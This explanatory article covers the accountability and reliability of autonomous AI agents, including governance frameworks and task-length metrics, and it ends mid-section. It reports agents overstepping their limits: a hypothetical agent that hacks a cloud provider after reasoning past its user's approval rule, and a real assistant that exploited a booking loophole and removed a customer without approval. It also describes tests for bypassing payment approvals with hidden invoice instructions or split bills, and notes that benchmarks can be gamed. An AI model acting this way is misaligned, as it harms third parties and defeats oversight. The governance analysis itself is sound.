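# Accountability and reliability of autonomous AI agents

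## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what does it mean to call one accountable or reliable?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions, using software tools, to reach a goal someone has set. It can edit files, send messages, update databases or make payments itself, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person then acts on. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and schedule work, and individuals use them as personal assistants. An agent is autonomous to the extent that it works without a person approving each step. Whether an agent deserves trust depends largely on its reliability, meaning how dependably it does its job, and on accountability, meaning whether some person or organisation answers for what it does.

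Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts any AI system equipped with tools for taking actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses a stricter definition. To qualify, a product had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change its surroundings through tools and handle loosely specified tasks. In practice, the researchers looked for at least three tool calls without human help and the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it. Anthropic's figures therefore cover much simpler systems than the index does.

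### The parts of an agent, and one task from start to finish

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to generate more text. The model by itself only generates output, some of which is a request to run a tool, such as a web browser or a payment service. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. The scaffold also holds the agent's standing instructions, memory and limits. Permissions determine what each tool can access, so one agent may only read a customer database while another may change it.

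The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps. An agent that can delete a database but must wait for approval every time has a wide action-space and little autonomy. If an agent works unsupervised all night inside a sealed test environment, it has a lot of autonomy but a narrow action-space.

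IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of Singapore's legal community, uses a hypothetical case that shows how the parts fit together. Alice has an AI personal assistant that operates a web browser much as a person would. She has linked it to an online document with her phone number and card details, including a payment limit. With every task, she tells it to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step. One day she tells it to sign up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight, when she is asleep.

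The model receives a picture of the browser window and generates an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. A browser tool performs the click and returns a new picture. Nobody checks these clicks. On an ordinary night the agent would complete the form, and Alice would see only the confirmation in the morning. In IMDA's version the agent cannot open her document, because the cloud company that hosts it, Z, is down for maintenance. The model generates a new plan to break into Z's servers, which nobody checks. The break-in succeeds, prolonging Z's outage and exposing other people's documents. Some of those people later lose money to identity theft. Before the break-in, the model had generated reasoning text saying that this step needed Alice's approval, and then that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

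Alice's main safeguard was a sentence in a prompt, so it worked only if the model generated a request for approval. A payment limit that the card company enforces would work regardless of what the model generated. IMDA recommends limits enforced outside the model where possible, such as access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool.

In practice, agents often take steps that nobody checks first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that some of them have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. It found signs of some human involvement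 in 73% of them and judged 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026 and rely on classifications by Claude, and "some human involvement" does not necessarily mean that a person approved the specific action.

### The people and organisations around an agent

Several parties had a hand in Alice's booking, and the same roles recur with almost any agent.

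| Actor | Role | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model on which the agent runs | The firm whose model generated the plan |
| Tool provider | Supplies the tools that the agent calls | The supplier of the browser tool |
| System provider | Builds a model and tools into a finished agent | Company Y, which made the assistant |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes or offers it to customers | Company Y |
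| Operator | Runs the agent day to day, sets its tasks and permissions, and supervises it | Alice |
| User | Uses the agent, at work or privately | Alice |
| Third party | Feels the effects without a contract with those who built or run the agent | The people whose documents leaked |

One firm may fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both model developer and system provider for Claude Code. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer, and its employees are the operators. The boundaries between roles can also be unclear. IMDA's working group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer, since she set some of the agent's limits, and it classed Z as a third party although the agent was already using Z's service. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all 30 agents in their index relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Many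 system providers therefore depend on a model that another company trained and can change.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

When users approve an agent's actions automatically, they show that they trust it, but not that it deserves their trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the one trusted. Good evidence sometimes supports trusting someone who turns out to be untrustworthy. For example, completing a hundred easy jobs without an error is a decent reason to trust an agent, but it is little evidence of how the agent will handle a hard one. Trustworthiness also depends on the job. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) illustrates this by comparing the needs of a nuclear non-proliferation analyst with those of a curious student.

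Some philosophers consider trust in artefacts a category mistake and prefer the word "reliance", as *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports. We trust people to be competent and also willing to do what we count on them for, and we may feel betrayed when they let us down, whereas an alarm clock that fails only disappoints us. For practical purposes, we can accept the objection and call an agent trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it for a particular task. The software can be competent, but any willingness to take care has to come from the people who build and run it. One reason to expect them to take care is that they may have to answer for the results.

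### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but writers on AI have widely adopted his definition. It is narrower than the everyday use of "accountability", which is often a loose term of praise for good conduct.

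A forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional body or a superior. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not come from the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, can expose a failing but must rely on others to enforce a remedy. Scholars have disputed whether accountability needs consequences. Bovens held that they must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

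Under this definition, Company Y is accountable for the break-in if, for example, a court can make it disclose how it tested Alice's agent, question its engineers and order it to pay damages. Transparency and control are often mistaken for accountability. If Y published the agent's logs, it would be more transparent, but nobody in particular would have to examine them and Y might face no consequences. Tightening the agent's permissions would be a form of control, which directs behaviour in advance without requiring anyone to explain it.

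Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. It overlaps with accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that people harmed by blameworthy action almost always have a claim to be part of the forum and demand explanations. But a minister may have to answer to parliament for an official's mistake without being personally to blame, and a careless developer may deserve blame even if no forum has the power to make them answer for what they did.

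Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as part of accountability. This fits Bovens's scheme, which includes damages and fines among the possible consequences. But a firm can pay a claim without explaining anything, or owe an explanation when it owes no money. IMDA's working group considered the possibility that everyone in Alice's case had taken reasonable care. If so, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, and a court might find nobody liable for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take such care. A regulator could still require Company Y to explain what its product did.

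### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

An agent can supply part of what a forum needs. Its logs can record each tool call, and the model can generate an explanation on request, although IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that led to the action. But an agent is hard to sanction, because it is not a legal person, has no money of its own to pay damages, and has no career to lose. Its operator can switch it off and the developer can retrain the model, but these are repairs rather than sanctions, and people and firms pay for them. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. In his account, the forum therefore questions a responsible party about the AI system, and the sanctions should lead that party to improve the system.

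It can even be hard to identify which agent to sanction. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and also enlists other companies' agents. When investigators ask about illegal network access three months later, some of the agents no longer exist.

The law could conceivably change this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites two models from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties every agent to a legally responsible human, and the other grants the agent legal personhood and assets to pay court judgments. Arbel and colleagues combine the two in an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Damages would take money and computing power that those systems need for their goals, giving them an incentive to avoid causing harm. The case for going beyond human liability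 is that owners cannot foresee or supervise everything a long-running agent does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds the harder problem of an agent whose owner nobody can identify.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), however, warns that designers and operators might point to an agent's autonomy to escape liability. The A-corp would need new legislation and a registry, and it relies on competition to eliminate companies whose AI managers work against each other. Even then, each A-corp would have a human owner on record. Currently, only people and organisations can bear the consequences of what an agent does, so they have to answer for it.

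### Reliability and capability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it performs, how well it performs when conditions change, and how predictable and limited in severity its failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew these elements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They point out that an average success rate can hide the difference between an agent that fails predictably and one that fails at random.

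Two agents that process invoices can each succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. Suppose the first fails on every invoice in a foreign currency, which make up a tenth of the total, while the second fails on a random tenth. Once the deployer has spotted the first agent's pattern, it can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. With the second agent, any invoice may be wrong, so somebody must check them all or accept the errors. If each agent processes the same domestic-currency invoice ten times, the first gets it right every time, while the second has about a one-in-three chance of ten correct results.

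The second agent is still more capable, since it can process every kind of invoice at least some of the time. Retrying often works when software can detect and undo a failure, which is easier with code that must pass a test than with a payment that has already gone out. The first agent is less capable, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that such a system can be highly reliable within its range. Counting failures also ignores their severity, since a badly formatted invoice and a deleted ledger each count as one.

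Reliability does not remove the need for accountability. Even if an assistant like Alice's went wrong only once in a million tasks, the people whose documents leaked that night would still have lost money. They have no contract with Company Y, and if nobody has to answer to them, they bear the loss. Having an accountable owner also does not make an unreliable agent safe to use. A wealthy company that accepts full responsibility can pay damages, but it cannot make leaked data private again, and its willingness to pay does not in itself lower the agent's error rate.

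Evidence about reliability also affects what an owner can fairly be asked to explain. A deployer that knows of the first agent's weakness and still gives it foreign invoices has an obvious failing to account for. The second agent's deployer can't tell which invoices will be wrong, but knows that roughly one in ten will be. Some members of IMDA's working group reasoned similarly that, because agents are now well known to be unpredictable, those who develop, deploy or use them might be taken to have foreseen and accepted the risk.

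## What do the published frameworks require of a trustworthy agent?

Governments, companies and international bodies have published many lists of what makes AI trustworthy. Most include reliability and accountability, along with requirements such as privacy and fairness. The older lists cover AI in general, but since 2023 several organisations have written frameworks specifically for agents, which give more detail on what an agent may do and who should supervise it. Almost all of this guidance is voluntary, and it mostly leaves each organisation to decide how reliable an agent has to be.

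### The general frameworks

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group put reliability under technical robustness and asked that a system work properly across a range of inputs and situations. Accountability covered audits, reports of harmful effects and redress for the people affected.

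The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles a month later and updated them in 2024. One of the five covers robustness, security and safety. Another makes the people and organisations involved accountable, according to their roles, for the proper functioning of AI systems, so the OECD's concept of accountability includes answering for reliability. The other three cover well-being, human rights (including privacy and fairness) and transparency.

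The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as the base for all the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It uses the engineering definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It pairs accountability with transparency and relates both to the other characteristics, which include safety, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. The framework sorts an organisation's work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), but NIST left each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment in December. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that now replaces "AI" in several US government documents.

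All three frameworks predate the wide use of agents, and they do not address many practical questions about them. For example, a company may accept that its payment agent should be robust and accountable and still not know whether to let it send money at night without approval.

### Frameworks written for agents

In OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early attempt to answer such questions, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that the parties in an agent's life cycle should agree on baseline responsibilities. They proposed seven practices: checking that the agent suits the task, limiting its actions, giving it sensible default behaviour, keeping its reasoning legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable, and being able to interrupt it. Most of these recur in the later frameworks.

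In August 2025, Anthropic published five principles for its own agents in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*: human control, transparency, alignment with what users want, privacy and security. Neither reliability nor accountability has its own principle, although better control and transparency would help with both. The company wrote that it "aims" to follow the principles and illustrated them with product settings. For example, Claude Code can read files by default but has to ask before changing them.

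Anthropic's follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to an agent's requests when a task involves dozens of actions. To address this, Anthropic added a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic also trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations. Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often.

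The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, is for companies adopting agents. The Forum reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years, while most organisations were unsure how to evaluate or govern them. IMDA drew on this paper for its distinction between action-space and autonomy. In May 2026 the Forum published a follow-up playbook, also called *AI Agents in Action*, which introduced an authorisation profile called the ACAP. An organisation uses the profile to set out what it has delegated to an agent, how the system's design limits the agent, and who oversees the agent in operation.

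#### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* has four parts and is the most detailed of the group. Singapore launched it in January 2026, and IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

Organisations should begin by assessing and limiting the risks. IMDA lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be, such as access to sensitive data and whether an action is reversible, and factors that make failure more likely, such as autonomy and task complexity. Dayos, an automation company, applied this approach to an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests by itself, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.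 For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Next, IMDA says organisations should make humans "meaningfully accountable". It suggests dividing duties among senior leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and agreeing obligations with outside suppliers by contract. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation should check regularly that this human approval is still effective.

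Most of IMDA's recommendations on reliability are in the part on technical controls. Before deployment, organisations should test whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. They should repeat the tests, including with slightly altered inputs, to check that the results are consistent. They should then release the agent gradually, monitor it and review significant changes, such as a new underlying model.

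Lastly, IMDA wants users to know what an agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the job if the agent is unavailable.

#### The security agencies' guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, is more cautious. Its cyber security centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping the task may be safer.

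This advice from the security agencies conflicts with an example that IMDA presents. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Read literally, the advice would probably rule this out, because payroll is not a low-risk task. The company uses strict controls to limit the risk. The human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer before each run, secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority, and the agent never receives salary figures or bank details.

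The agencies treat accountability as a separate risk category. In one of their scenarios, several agents approve payments together, and fragmented logs make it hard to work out which component or design choice caused an error. They recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and that developers build in thorough logging by default.

In August, ASD (2026) applied the guidance to a real incident that resembles Alice's. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. ASD cited the case as an example of an agent using a loophole to achieve its goal in an unintended way.

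#### NIST's work on agents

NIST has not yet produced a single framework for agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) combines voluntary guidelines, shared protocols, and research into how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. The guidelines are meant to inform industry-led standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the work on identity in October 2026.

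The same month, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit deployers. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Under the practices, an organisation should prepare for such incidents, detect them, preserve evidence, shut down the activity, verify containment before restarting, and then notify affected parties, the government and the public.

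### What the frameworks ask, and of whom

| Framework | Latest version and status | Who should act | Can anyone test it? | If an organisation falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | 2023 white paper | Each party in the agent's life cycle | Only after someone defines each practice more closely | No penalty |
| Anthropic | August 2025, with an April 2026 follow-up; company policy | Anthropic | Product settings, yes; the principles have no thresholds | No stated penalty |
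| World Economic Forum | November 2025 paper and May 2026 playbook; advisory | Organisations adopting agents | Depends on the authorisation profile each one writes | Left to the organisation |
| IMDA | Version 1.5, May 2026, updated in June; voluntary | Mainly deployers, with duties for their teams, suppliers and users | Partly: it lists tests but no pass marks | No penalty, but existing law applies |
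| ASD's ACSC | May 2026; guidance | Developers, vendors and operators | Partly: many technical controls are easy to check | No penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026; voluntary | Mainly organisations training or evaluating agents | Partly, through drills and records | No penalty |

IMDA's framework puts most of the burden on deployers, even when another company built the agent. A deployer may be unable to see how a supplier's agent works, so IMDA advises it to demand logs and security features, and to choose another product or narrow the agent's job if the supplier cannot provide them. A small firm may have little chance of getting a large supplier to agree to such terms. The security agencies assign more of the work to developers, who should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and build in points where people can intervene. Vendors and operators should then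 release the agent in stages and monitor it.

How testable a requirement is depends largely on how specific it is. An auditor can easily check whether an agent has its own identity or can alter its own logs. The property company City Developments Limited had an outside firm, Knovel Engineering, test whether its internal agent respected limits on data access. Knovel used seven user accounts across four business areas. Its testers logged in as users with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data they were not entitled to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The test provides good evidence about one property of one system because the right outcome was clear in advance.

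"Meaningful oversight" and "reliable implementation" are much harder to test, because people can reasonably disagree about what would satisfy them. The measurements are also immature. The security agencies warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist malicious instructions or how reliably they flag uncertainty. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents when MDDI announced the framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

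The compared documents are weakest on consequences, since none of them creates a fine or a right to compensation. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance in Singapore is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A deployer therefore faces no penalty for ignoring the framework but can still lose a lawsuit if its agent causes harm.

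### What would prove that one requirement is met?

Both IMDA and the security agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. If a company's agent pays suppliers and a manager must approve any payment above $1,000, an instruction in the agent's prompt would show only that the company intended the manager to approve those payments. Proving that the approvals happen would require evidence about the software, the manager and the records.

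A tester could start by trying to get large payments through without approval, perhaps with an urgent request from a senior executive, an invoice containing hidden instructions, or a $1,800 bill split into two payments of $900. The tester should also disconnect the approval system, since IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when no supervisor is reachable.

If the system blocks all 300 attempts, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unapproved payments is below 1%, because a system that let through 1% of attempts would have only a 5% chance of blocking all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them blocked. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the agent will face in use, which is difficult to guarantee when attackers keep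 inventing new methods.

Proving that something almost never happens therefore takes a lot of effort if the company relies on testing alone. The company would have a stronger case if its payment system rejected every payment above $1,000 that lacked a manager's digital signature. An auditor could inspect that rule directly, and the rule would not depend on the model, just as the limit on Alice's card does not. The split invoice would still get through unless the rule counted the total paid to each supplier.

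The company must also show that the manager is checking the agent's requests. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond, since a low rejection rate or very quick responses may signal rubber-stamping. But a manager who approves 99 out of 100 requests may be careless, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. The company could tell which by occasionally inserting requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many the manager catches.

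Finally, the company needs a record of each request, who approved it and what the agent then did, stored where the agent cannot edit it. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the agent's tools. With all this, it could make a convincing case that the approval requirement works. The frameworks still leave the company to decide whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable.

### Do principles without thresholds settle anything?

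Critics raised this problem before agents became common. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have had more effect. He argued that AI developers lack medicine's common aims, professional norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice and mechanisms for holding practitioners to account. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, complained that the group had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which were uses of AI that Europe should rule out.

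The criticism applies to agents too. IMDA tells organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but the harm may fall on someone else. If Company Y judged a small chance of a break-in acceptable, the strangers whose documents leaked had no say. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) similarly objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary, so those parties cannot insist on it.

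Defenders of such frameworks reply that voluntary principles often become binding later. For example, several of the European group's requirements, including human oversight and robustness, became legal duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Companies also adapt their voluntary practices as laws arrive. OpenAI (2026), for instance, published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety work matches requirements in California and the EU. Contracts can make recommendations binding sooner. If a deployer copies IMDA's recommendations on logging or performance guarantees into an agreement with its supplier, the supplier can be in breach for ignoring them.

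Some laws refer to specific frameworks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some companies that discover violations through an internal review. To qualify, a company must substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

Published guidance can also influence what a court regards as reasonable care in a negligence case. It is evidence, not a binding rule, and following common practice is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the industry did not generally supply them. A deployer could similarly follow every popular framework and still miss an obvious precaution. Negligence is easier to argue when a deployer ignored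 the guidance. For example, a company that gave an agent unrestricted access to sensitive records after May 2026 would have to explain why it ignored a public warning from six government agencies.

The defenders' reply is more convincing about accountability than about reliability. A court, regulator or customer can use the frameworks to ask a deployer for its risk assessment, its approval rules and the name of the person responsible for the agent. But if the deployer reports that its agent succeeds 97% of the time, the frameworks offer no way to judge whether that is good enough for the job.

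## How is success on long, multi-step tasks measured?

A deployer that reports a 97% success rate leaves out how long the tasks were and whether the agent would succeed on the same tasks again. An agent that books one class correctly 97% of the time will complete fifty bookings without a mistake only about 22% of the time, if its errors are independent. An agent that processed an invoice correctly yesterday may get the same invoice wrong today. Researchers measure the effects of task length and repetition separately, and both results depend on the number of test runs and the quality of the answer key.

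### How errors add up

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps fail independently, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it needs to succeed at about 99.9% of individual steps. Small gains in per-step accuracy therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent at 99% per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, while one at 99.9% has the same chance of completing 693.

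The formula assumes that every error ruins the task, but agents can often notice and repair their errors. If Alice's assistant clicks on the wrong date, the next screenshot of the browser shows the mistake, and the assistant can correct it before confirming the booking. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

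Errors can also be correlated. For example, an agent might misread the instructions at the start of one task in a hundred, get every step of that task wrong, and make no other mistakes. If each task has 100 steps, its average accuracy is 99% per step and it completes 99% of its tasks, compared with 37% if its errors were independent. Step accuracy alone therefore cannot predict how often an agent completes long tasks.

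Correlation can also make long tasks harder than the formula suggests. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model had to look up some words and add their values to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so that only execution could go wrong. Even models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate over later turns.

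To find out why, they planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at a given later turn. Larger models could execute more steps but still showed this effect, which the researchers called self-conditioning. Models that generate reasoning before they answer did not show it, and one of them, GPT-5, executed more than 1,000 steps in a single response. The task is much simpler than most real work because it involves no tools or decisions, and the models are now more than a year old. But the experiment shows that an agent's early mistakes can raise its later error rate.

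### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) designed a system to keep errors from accumulating. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

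The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, but not the rest of the history, which could have contained errors. The system sampled answers until one move was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because those were more likely to be wrong.

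A single call was wrong about 0.2% of the time, which would have produced more than 2,000 errors over the whole puzzle. The system instead collects votes on each move until one option leads by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, the right move wins with probability at least pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ). With k = 3, the error rate is about one in 100 million per move, which gives about a 99% chance of getting every move right. In the experiment, the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

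The method worked because the puzzle splits into small steps that each have one right answer, and because the researchers already knew the strategy. Few business tasks are like this. Voting also depends on largely independent errors. If a model misreads the currency on a certain invoice every time, the wrong amount wins the vote.

### METR's time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may write a program in a single step while another takes thirty. The best-known alternative is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR chose this measure partly because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

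As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate P to the task's length t:

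ln(P/(1−P)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here α reflects how able the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

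Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Ajeya Cotra of METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The newest figures come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

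#### How precise are the estimates?

The trend is clearer than any single value. Cotra gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and did not take the central figure literally. The suite had too few long tasks to distinguish between the strongest agents, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update used an enlarged suite with much longer tasks.

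Long tasks are also hard to time. When METR (2026) released an earlier enlargement of the suite in January, people had completed only five of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the rest had estimated times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reported that experts supplied the times for 29% of all 228 tasks in that version. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon. Developers could gain those successes by training on similar tasks, even if the agent was no better at anything else.

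Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether equal jumps in the horizon represent equal progress. Using results from 26 AI models, they replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which predicted success on unseen data better than METR's method did. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

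#### Do the horizons carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check, while most jobs are messier. METR reports that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. METR bases task lengths on how long the work takes people who are new to the problem, so an experienced employee may finish a two-hour task much faster.

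*Research acceleration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's own researchers use agents. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Success varied greatly with the type of work. The agents managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

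On these figures, the 50% horizon in OpenAI's research work is a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap at 80% success. He extrapolated METR's trend to 26.7 hours for the leading model in September, which he calculated was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because software can grade them. His comparison has weaknesses, since he estimated the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI capability, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, an agent's published horizon may not apply to a deployer's own work.

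### What does a 50% horizon imply about higher reliability?

Few deployers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task it can complete at 90% or 99%. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to work this out in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

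P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

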